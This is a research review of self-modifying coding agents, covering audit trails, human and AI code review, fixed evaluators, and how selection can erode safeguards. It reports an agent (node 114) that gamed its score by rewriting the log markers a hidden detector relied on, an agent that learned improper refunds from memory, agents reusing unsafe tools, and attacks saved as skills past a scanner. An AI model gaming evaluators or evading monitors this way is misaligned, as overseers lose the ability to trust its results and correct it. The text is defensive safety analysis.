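To study tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and led the agent to write a tool, and the second brought a security risk. In one pair, the agent wrote a tool to unpack archive files, then had to unpack an archive that might contain a path leading out of the folder, such as `/project/../secrets`.

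Across eight language models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In about half of the unsafe cases, the tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Another language model made these judgements. Some of the failures might have happened even if the agent had written fresh code for the second task. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning each new tool and checking it again before reuse, but they didn't test this.

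In tests of agents that wrapped outside software as tools, the best of six models refused software containing hidden malicious code in only 7.3% of cases. A prompt to assess safety beforehand raised this rate to 69%.

A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then spent three rounds repairing software and recorded strategies that had worked in its memory. With these strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the requests. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

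In a simulated customer-service test, an agent behaved steadily for more than 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It stored the experience in memory and began offering refunds that it shouldn't have. Each entry in such a memory could look like an accurate record of a satisfied customer.

Retraining the weights led to a slower decline in safety. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

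The workflow experiment started with an agent that gave a single answer to each coding task. After automatic optimisation on ordinary programming problems, the agent generated three answers and combined them, and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues traced part of this drop to the combining step, which tended to select the most detailed answer. For a harmful request, that could be the most dangerous one. Adding a safety instruction to this step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

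## Whether readable diffs and a recorded lineage make changes auditable

Many of the faults that agents passed on in these experiments were in readable text, such as an instruction about certificates or a note about a refund. Zhang and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine's record of code changes and evaluations as a "complete, auditable lineage". Whether someone can audit a system by reading such a record depends on four premises:

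1. Every change that matters appears in the diff.
2. A reader can tell what a change will do from its text.
3. Readers keep pace with the changes.
4. The reader is independent of the system that made the changes.

The argument needs all four, because a harmful change can get through if any one of them fails.

### What a diff leaves out

A diff shows only changes to the files it compares. For most agents, the most important thing it leaves out is the language model. In the Polyglot run, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit their own code and o3-mini to solve the benchmark's tasks. Changing a model may take one line of configuration, or none if the provider updates the model without changing its name. The evolved scaffold scored very differently with o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which shows that changing the model can have a larger effect than most code edits.

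Researchers don't always know exactly which model they used. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a study of AI reviewers, recorded which models the experiment requested but not which versions the providers served.

A diff shows changes to an agent's prompt if the prompt is part of the code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it may not if the agent loads the prompt from a database. Stored data is harder to track because the agent changes it during ordinary work. The customer-service agent that began giving unreasonable refunds had changed only its memory. Task files can matter too, as with the Polyglot solutions that Roesner and Kohno found in the version history.

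Recording everything around the code, or holding it constant, can close most of these gaps. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), a benchmark for long series of programming requests, packs each series into an offline copy of the whole software environment with fixed versions of every package, so a package update can't change the results unnoticed. The offline copy can't hold constant the version of a model that runs on a provider's servers.

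### Reading node 114's diff as a reviewer

Node 114 got its perfect score by removing the markers that a detector of invented tool calls relied on. In shortened form, the main part of its diff is:

```
- {TOOL_USED_MARKER: tool_name},
- {TOOL_INPUT_MARKER: tool_input},
- {TOOL_RESULT_MARKER: tool_result}
+ "tool_invocation": {"name": ..., "input": ..., "result": ...}
```

The old code wrote three log entries, each under its own marker, and the new code writes one entry with three named fields. The log still contains the tool's name, input and result, so a reviewer checking for lost information would find none. The comment in the code describes the change as a "structured format". A second edit does the same for the model's reply and skips the entry if the reply is empty. Both edits look like tidying, and many reviewers would probably approve them.

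A reviewer can see the harm only if they know that another program checks for those markers. A careful reviewer would search for other uses of `TOOL_USED_MARKER` before approving its removal, but the search might have missed the detector here, because the researchers had hidden it from the agents and it may not have been in the code under review.

The agent's instructions would have been more useful, because a reviewer who compared the diff with their rule against changing the markers could have rejected the edit without knowing anything about the detector.

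*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) reports three small experiments on faults that depend on knowledge outside the code. Claude found all five planted bugs in every run when they were textbook errors. But when it reviewed a function that estimated interest rates by a method bond markets don't use, it approved the method in all five runs and raised an unrelated concern about sorting. In a later test, four AI reviewers all missed a violation of a medical coding rule.

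Executable tests of the correct behaviour caught every bug, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. In the second experiment, Zietsman at first made the mistake of including the conventions that the code broke in the functions' descriptions. The reviewer could simply compare the descriptions with the code, so Zietsman had to remove the conventions.

Prompt changes are even harder to judge by reading. Someone who read the instruction about test servers would have had to run the agent to learn that it also skipped certificate checks on public websites.

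### Changes that are harmful only together

Suppose an agent's file tool can write only inside the project folder and refuses to follow links. One change lets it follow links to open shared folders within the project. This is harmless because no link leads outside the project. A later change lets the agent create links to avoid copying large files, which would also have been harmless with the original tool. Together, the two changes let the agent create a link to any folder on the computer and write through it. The second diff shows only the new command for creating links, because the code that follows them was changed earlier.

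A lineage of 20 changes contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so nobody can review every combination. A reviewer could instead read the cumulative diff from the first version to the current one, which would show both link changes together. But this diff grows as the system changes, and the reviewer still has to notice the connection between them.

Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that later changes often damage earlier ones. They gave ten coding agents series of 20 requests based on the histories of real projects. Each request started a new conversation, and the agent worked on the code as it had left it after the previous request. Depending on the model, in 23% to 43% of attempts the agent broke a test the code had previously passed, usually a test of its own earlier work. These were ordinary bugs, and some may have been visible in a single diff, so the figures don't show how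 often two harmless changes combine into a harmful one.

Undetected mistakes also made later work harder. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code.

### Whether readers keep pace

The main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 changes in about two weeks. One person could probably have read them all. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), developers took an average of 42 minutes to review a small program. At that rate, 80 reviews would take 56 hours. Zhang and colleagues monitored the code changes but didn't require human approval to accept them, and the system evaluated them without human intervention.

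Even reviewers who read every change can miss faults. Tufano and colleagues planted 48 problems in 12 programs of up to 528 lines and had 29 developers review them. Without automated help, the developers found a median of half the planted problems. Most of these concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, so the result is only a rough guide to how often a reviewer would notice a harmful change.

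Reviewers have less time for each change when AI increases the number of changes. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. By April 2026, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Total volume had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

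| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. If a commented review catches half of all faults, as in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, and a silent approval catches none, human reviewers went from catching about 20% of faults to about 10%. This estimate is very rough, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

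The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that the reversal rate misses defects and maintainability problems. For an audit, the faults that nobody has noticed matter most. The company also had an unlimited budget for AI tools, so the increase in output was probably larger than usual.

Companies that use AI to build AI face the same pressure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

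Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. Reviewers may also become less skilled at checking code. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library became worse at reading and debugging code.

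### Whether an AI reviewer is independent

Companies that can't review all their code by hand increasingly use language models to review it, but these may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether finished implementations were correct, and they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The models weren't told who wrote the code, so favouritism is probably not the main reason for their errors.

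Favouritism can make the problem worse when a model reviews its own work in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten frontier models on tasks that included judging code and approving pull requests. Models often gave an action a better rating when the conversation presented it as their own. The bias was strongest for actions they had just generated and much weaker or absent for the work of people or other models. Testing a reviewer on prepared examples can therefore make it look more impartial than it is in practice. However, a strong model may prefer its own answers to a weak model's because they are better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that many earlier studies mistook such differences in quality for favouritism.

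Adding a review by a different model seems to help, but it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from using a different model. Song tested reviewers on 30 AI-written programs and documents, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the original model in new conversations found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4, from another developer, raised the share to 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a more capable reviewer. A small model from a different developer did no better than the original model.

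A reviewer that can change the code may do more harm than good. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed solutions by GPT-5.5, fixing 26 incorrect ones and breaking 5 correct ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 incorrect ones and broke 13 correct ones. When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 3.

The evidence is better for models trained as critics. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which such models caught more bugs than unaided people. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, though a person working with a model did this less often than the model alone.

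Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This is a substantial benefit, because those bugs had reached users despite the company's existing checks. But Anthropic says its engineers wrote that code, so the result is little evidence of how well Claude reviews code written by Claude.

Human reviewers can lose their independence too. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a review by ChatGPT before they started. The review identified 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who received it ended with a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone. They mostly looked at the places the automated review had flagged, and together they commented on 371 different lines, against 484 for those without it. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend reading the code first and consulting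 the automated review afterwards. A newer model would probably find more of the problems, but reviewers might also rely on it more.

Independence also doesn't help if the reviewer judges by the wrong standard, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent's review committee did when it approved skipping certificate checks.

### What diffs and lineages do well

A lineage is most useful once someone suspects a fault. If the fault persists in every later version, an auditor can test the middle version to learn which half of the lineage contains the change that introduced it, then repeat with that half. For a chain of 80 changes, this takes at most seven tests. The diff for that change then narrows the search to the lines that changed.

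An auditor could search a series of saved weights in the same way and find the update that caused a problem, but couldn't read what that update changed. Developers can restore an old copy of the weights as easily as an old copy of the code. With readable code, they can also remove one bad instruction and keep later improvements that don't depend on it.

Rolling back the code doesn't recover files that the faulty version deleted, and the restored agent may still read memories or skills that the faulty version stored. An archive meant to support rollback therefore needs a copy of the agent's data from each version as well as its code.

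### Records to keep with each diff

A provenance record covers much of what a diff leaves out. It lists everything that produced a version and everything the version runs with, including the models, prompts, stored data, software packages and evaluator. For files, the record can include a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file does. Users of a hosted model can't hash its weights, so they have to rely on the provider's version name and regularly repeat a fixed set of tests to detect unannounced changes.

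The agent shouldn't be the only source of this record. When Song audited the data from earlier experiments, 92% of the reviewer's findings in one run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song excluded the run because it wasn't possible to establish that the findings were unedited model output.

Behavioural tests help where the text of a change doesn't reveal its effect. Rerunning all earlier tests on each complete new version can also detect harmful combinations of changes. For example, a test that tries to write outside the project through a link would fail as soon as the agent had both link features.

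Someone other than the agent should write at least some of these tests. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents submitted work once their own tests passed, although passing them barely reduced the chance of a mistake. With no outside feedback, the agents completed 51% of the series on average. They completed 59% when the researchers told them after each failed request that verification had failed and allowed one repair. But with these repairs, the share of series in which the agent broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

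A stated purpose gives the reader something to compare the code with, but the agent's own description isn't enough. Node 114's comment about a structured format was accurate as far as it went. The record also needs limits that people have set, such as the rule against changing the markers. For node 114, the added records might have looked like this:

| Record | Possible entry | What a reviewer could learn |
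|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Reduce invented tool calls without changing the markers | The edit breaks a stated limit |
| Behavioural test | Send the same tool call through the old and new code and compare the logs | The markers have disappeared |
| Provenance | The feature request, the model and its full output, and the versions of the agent and detector | Whether the request or the model introduced the idea of removing the markers |

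These records take time to read, so they don't by themselves help people keep pace. Equivalence proofs could reduce the workload by removing pure refactorings from the review queue. Bodkin and colleagues propose checking a sample of the work through "comprehension audits". An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, development that depends on it stops until they can.

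Sampling is good at detecting a general lack of understanding. If the people responsible don't understand 30% of their changes, ten random audits have a 97% chance of finding at least one such change. But if only one change in a thousand is harmful, ten audits have a 1% chance of selecting a harmful one. Even then, the audit might not expose the harm, because Bodkin and colleagues don't require staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour.

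## Which parts a self-modifying system should be unable to change

People who can't examine every change a system makes to itself can still prevent it from changing some of its parts. These fixed parts may include the evaluator, the rule for choosing parents, the sandbox, the log of the agent's actions or a proof checker.

A part is fixed only if something outside the system, such as file permissions or a separate computer, prevents edits to it. An instruction to leave it alone isn't enough. Node 114 could remove the detector's markers, against its instructions, because it could edit the code that wrote them.

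### Why the Gödel machine fixes so little

The Gödel machine may replace even its proof searcher once it has a proof, while the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its benchmark or any of its selection process.

This difference makes sense given the evidence each system uses to judge a change. A proof in favour of a new proof searcher accounts for what that searcher will do later (if the machine can find such a proof despite Löb's theorem), but a benchmark score doesn't. If an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could change the rule for choosing parents and made it worse, its own score wouldn't fall, because the damage would appear only in later generations. The score is therefore poor evidence about changes to the selection process, and keeping that process fixed avoids relying on the score to judge them.

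### How Hyperagents works

The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed step to decide what to improve. In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues replaced this step with an editable meta agent so that the system could also improve at tasks other than coding.

A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a task agent and a meta agent. At first, the task agent passes each task to a language model in one call and returns the response. The meta agent starts with a shell tool, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It can see the results of earlier evaluations and how many rounds remain, and it decides what to change.

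In each round, the system chooses a parent from the archive, and the parent's meta agent edits a copy of the whole program. The evaluator then tests the copy's task agent. If the meta agent has also edited the copy's meta agent, the new version will make the edits when that copy becomes a parent. The meta agent may change prompts, tools, memory, error handling, control flow and the number of calls to the language model, within a time limit for each round.

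Meta agents used this freedom to build tools for their own work, such as a record of scores across generations and a memory of past failures. In one case, a hyperagent that predicted whether conferences would accept research papers predicted acceptance for 99% of them and was right 49% of the time. The hyperagent had added a check for one-sided predictions, which warned the meta agent, and accuracy rose to 63% after the correction. The fixed evaluator helped because it kept the meta agent from hiding the problem by redefining a correct answer.

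### Results against the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported medians. On the full Polyglot coding benchmark, Hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

They then had the system work on two other domains in the same run. One was predicting decisions on papers. The other was writing reward functions, the formulas that tell a simulated four-legged robot in training how well it is doing. The training task was to make the robot walk forward, and the test task was to raise its body as high as possible. After 100 rounds, the best agents had these scores on the test tasks:

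| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0% | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each domain by hand | 59.0% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with the first meta agent making every edit | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 71.0% | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the differences. A coin toss would be right about half the time, but the first agent scored 0% because its answers were in the wrong format. Formatting errors probably also explain the other zeros in most runs. The hand-adapted version is a fairer comparison, and Hyperagents' lead over it wasn't statistically significant. The system therefore seems to have matched manual adaptation to a new domain, which is still useful.

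A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the meta agents had improved. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from these runs and had them improve a task agent that graded solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They didn't let the meta agents change themselves during this test. After 50 rounds, the best task agents had gained 62 percentage points, while those produced by the original meta agent had gained nothing.

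This advantage may be mostly a faster start. After 200 rounds with self-modification allowed throughout, transferred hyperagents reached 64% and new ones reached 61%, which wasn't a significant difference. The paper says these results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

The researchers ran the generated code in containers with a restricted workspace, no general internet access, and limits on time, memory and computation. They hid the test tasks from both agents, supervised the experiments, and published logs of prompts, tool calls, code changes and failures. They acknowledge that hiding the test tasks doesn't stop an agent from gaming the training tasks, and that such safeguards may become infeasible as systems grow more capable.

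### Whether selection removes safeguards

Making the evaluator and the sandbox unchangeable doesn't protect a safety check inside the agent's own code. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that such a check faces the same selection pressure as any other code. A safeguard usually takes time or blocks some actions that would have raised the score, so a version without it scores slightly higher and has more descendants. No agent has to intend this, because an edit meant to save time can remove the safeguard. If the system can also rewrite the process that makes the edits, a safety rule in that process is no better protected.

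The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection formula suggests how strong this pressure might be. Suppose a permission check makes an agent fail two tasks it would otherwise solve on a 60-task test, lowering its score from 53.3% to 50%. If both versions have the same number of children, the one without the check is about 17% more likely to become a parent. This advantage could matter a great deal over many generations. But a two-task difference is well within the test's noise, so luck could easily outweigh the advantage in a run of only 80 agents.

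Lin and colleagues calculate that if safety compliance fell by 1% in each generation, it would fall by 40% over 50 generations. The arithmetic is right, but the 1% is an assumption. They cite other research to support their premises, including a finding that safety training reduces a model's reasoning performance, but they don't measure how often selection removes a safeguard.

Their own experiment tested a different danger. They gave 40 malicious inputs to two open-source AI assistants, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes automatically turns its experience into executable skills, and it saved all 40 attacks as skills. Its security scanner doesn't check skills created this way. When the researchers sent the same attacks through the route the scanner does check, it blocked only one. This is strong evidence that a safeguard can fail if updates bypass it, but weak evidence about selection, because an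 attacker supplied the harmful content and versions didn't compete with each other.

Two earlier examples come closer, since neither involved an attacker. But the workflow that Shao and colleagues optimised became less safe because of an added step rather than a deleted safeguard. Node 114 did disable a detector, but that detector produced the search's score.

Chen and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether repeated selection for usefulness weakens safety when nobody is attacking the system. They say researchers would need harmless candidate changes, a fixed set of safety tests, and records of which changes the system selected and rejected to answer it. The argument is plausible enough to justify keeping important safeguards out of code the system can edit, even though nobody seems to know how quickly selection would remove them.

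A self-modifying system can also lose a safeguard with no visible effect. *Masked Erosion* (2026) considers safeguards that are redundant with the current language model. For example, an agent's prompt may forbid deleting files outside the project when its model already avoids doing so. Removing the rule changes no test result, so the edit passes even a check of the agent's behaviour. The loss may become apparent only when someone replaces the model. One simple protection, which the paper includes among its test conditions, is to restore the parent's safety text after every edit.

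The evaluators and sandboxes of the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents are fixed, so Lin and colleagues are wrong that every component of a self-evolving agent, including its defences, is mutable. Their argument is better understood as a reason to have a fixed part.

### What an unchangeable evaluator costs

A fixed evaluator may limit how far a system can improve. Zhang and colleagues found that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible. Once an agent solves nearly every task in a set, further improvements no longer show up in its score.

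The evidence that a fixed selection rule limits improvement is weaker. In a preliminary experiment, the system started by choosing parents at random and could rewrite this rule. It reinvented several standard methods, including one that gives a bonus to agents with few children. Averaged over the paper and robot tasks, the final score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the researchers' fixed rule. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment gives little reason to make selection editable yet.

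An evaluator can also go out of date, as SWE-bench Verified did. The paper-review task rewards agreement with past conference decisions, so the agent learns the reviewers' biases along with their standards. If those standards change, a fixed evaluator will keep rewarding the old ones.

Preventing a system from editing its evaluator doesn't stop it from gaming the evaluation, because it can still change the evaluator's input. Node 114 changed the log that the detector read without changing the detector. The leaked answers in Polyglot's version history likewise gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a way to pass tests that it couldn't edit.

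The fixed part therefore has to include the whole path from the agent's behaviour to its score. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, describe a system in which this path needs particular care. A hyper agent and a task agent together redesign optimisation algorithms, and the code they work on includes the evaluation protocol. The score is

$$\frac{\text{starting value} - \text{value found}}{\text{starting value} - \text{best possible value}}.$$

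If an algorithm starts at 100 and gets down to 20 on a problem whose lowest possible value is 0, it scores 0.8. A hypothetical edit that changed the recorded lowest value from 0 to 10 would raise the score to 0.89 without improving the algorithm. A separate program that recalculated the score from its own copy of the problems would make this edit harmless.

### Changing the fixed part only with permission

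A middle course is to let the fixed part change only when a person decides to change it or when the change comes with a certificate. This suits the evaluator better than the sandbox or the action log. An evaluator needs occasional changes because tasks become too easy and tests turn out to be wrong. An agent rarely needs a new sandbox or action log to solve its tasks, and a mistake in either could hide or worsen every other fault, so there is little reason to let the agent change them at all.

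Certificates work well for making an evaluator stricter. Suppose a system tries to add ten tests to its evaluator, which accepts only versions that pass every test. A small checker can confirm that all the old tests are still there, unchanged. Any version that passes the new set would also have passed the old one. But the system could never remove a faulty test under this rule, and it could add tests that only its own descendants are likely to pass. A person would have to decide on removals and should probably approve additions too. The checker also has to stay fixed, though it's much smaller than the evaluator.

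A certificate based on measurements is more flexible. *Masked Erosion* cites a system that accepts a change to safety text only if safety improves and usefulness doesn't fall. Such a system requires a reliable measure of safety, which needs the same protection as the original evaluator.

OpenClaw holds proposed skills in a queue until the user approves them, and all 40 attacks ended up there. Lin and colleagues count this as a 100% block rate, but it doesn't show that a user would have rejected the attacks. A user who sees many harmless proposals may start approving them without reading them. Requiring approval only for changes to the fixed part would produce far fewer requests than requiring it for every new skill.

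Each change to the evaluator also makes the stored scores outdated. With 40 agents in the archive and 60 tasks per agent, retesting them all takes 2,400 attempts. If the system skips this, it may keep choosing parents that did well only under the faulty test. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a refresh step that updates scores, feedback and selection data before the search resumes.

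Human approval also makes the system less autonomous. Chen and colleagues discuss a formal result that, under certain assumptions, a system can't combine continuous self-modification, complete isolation and unchanging safety. Approval removes some of the isolation, because people outside the system influence what it becomes, and the system has to wait for them. Lin and colleagues define a self-evolving agent as one that doesn't need human approval for each step, so by that definition, the assistant that held back every attack wasn't fully self-evolving.
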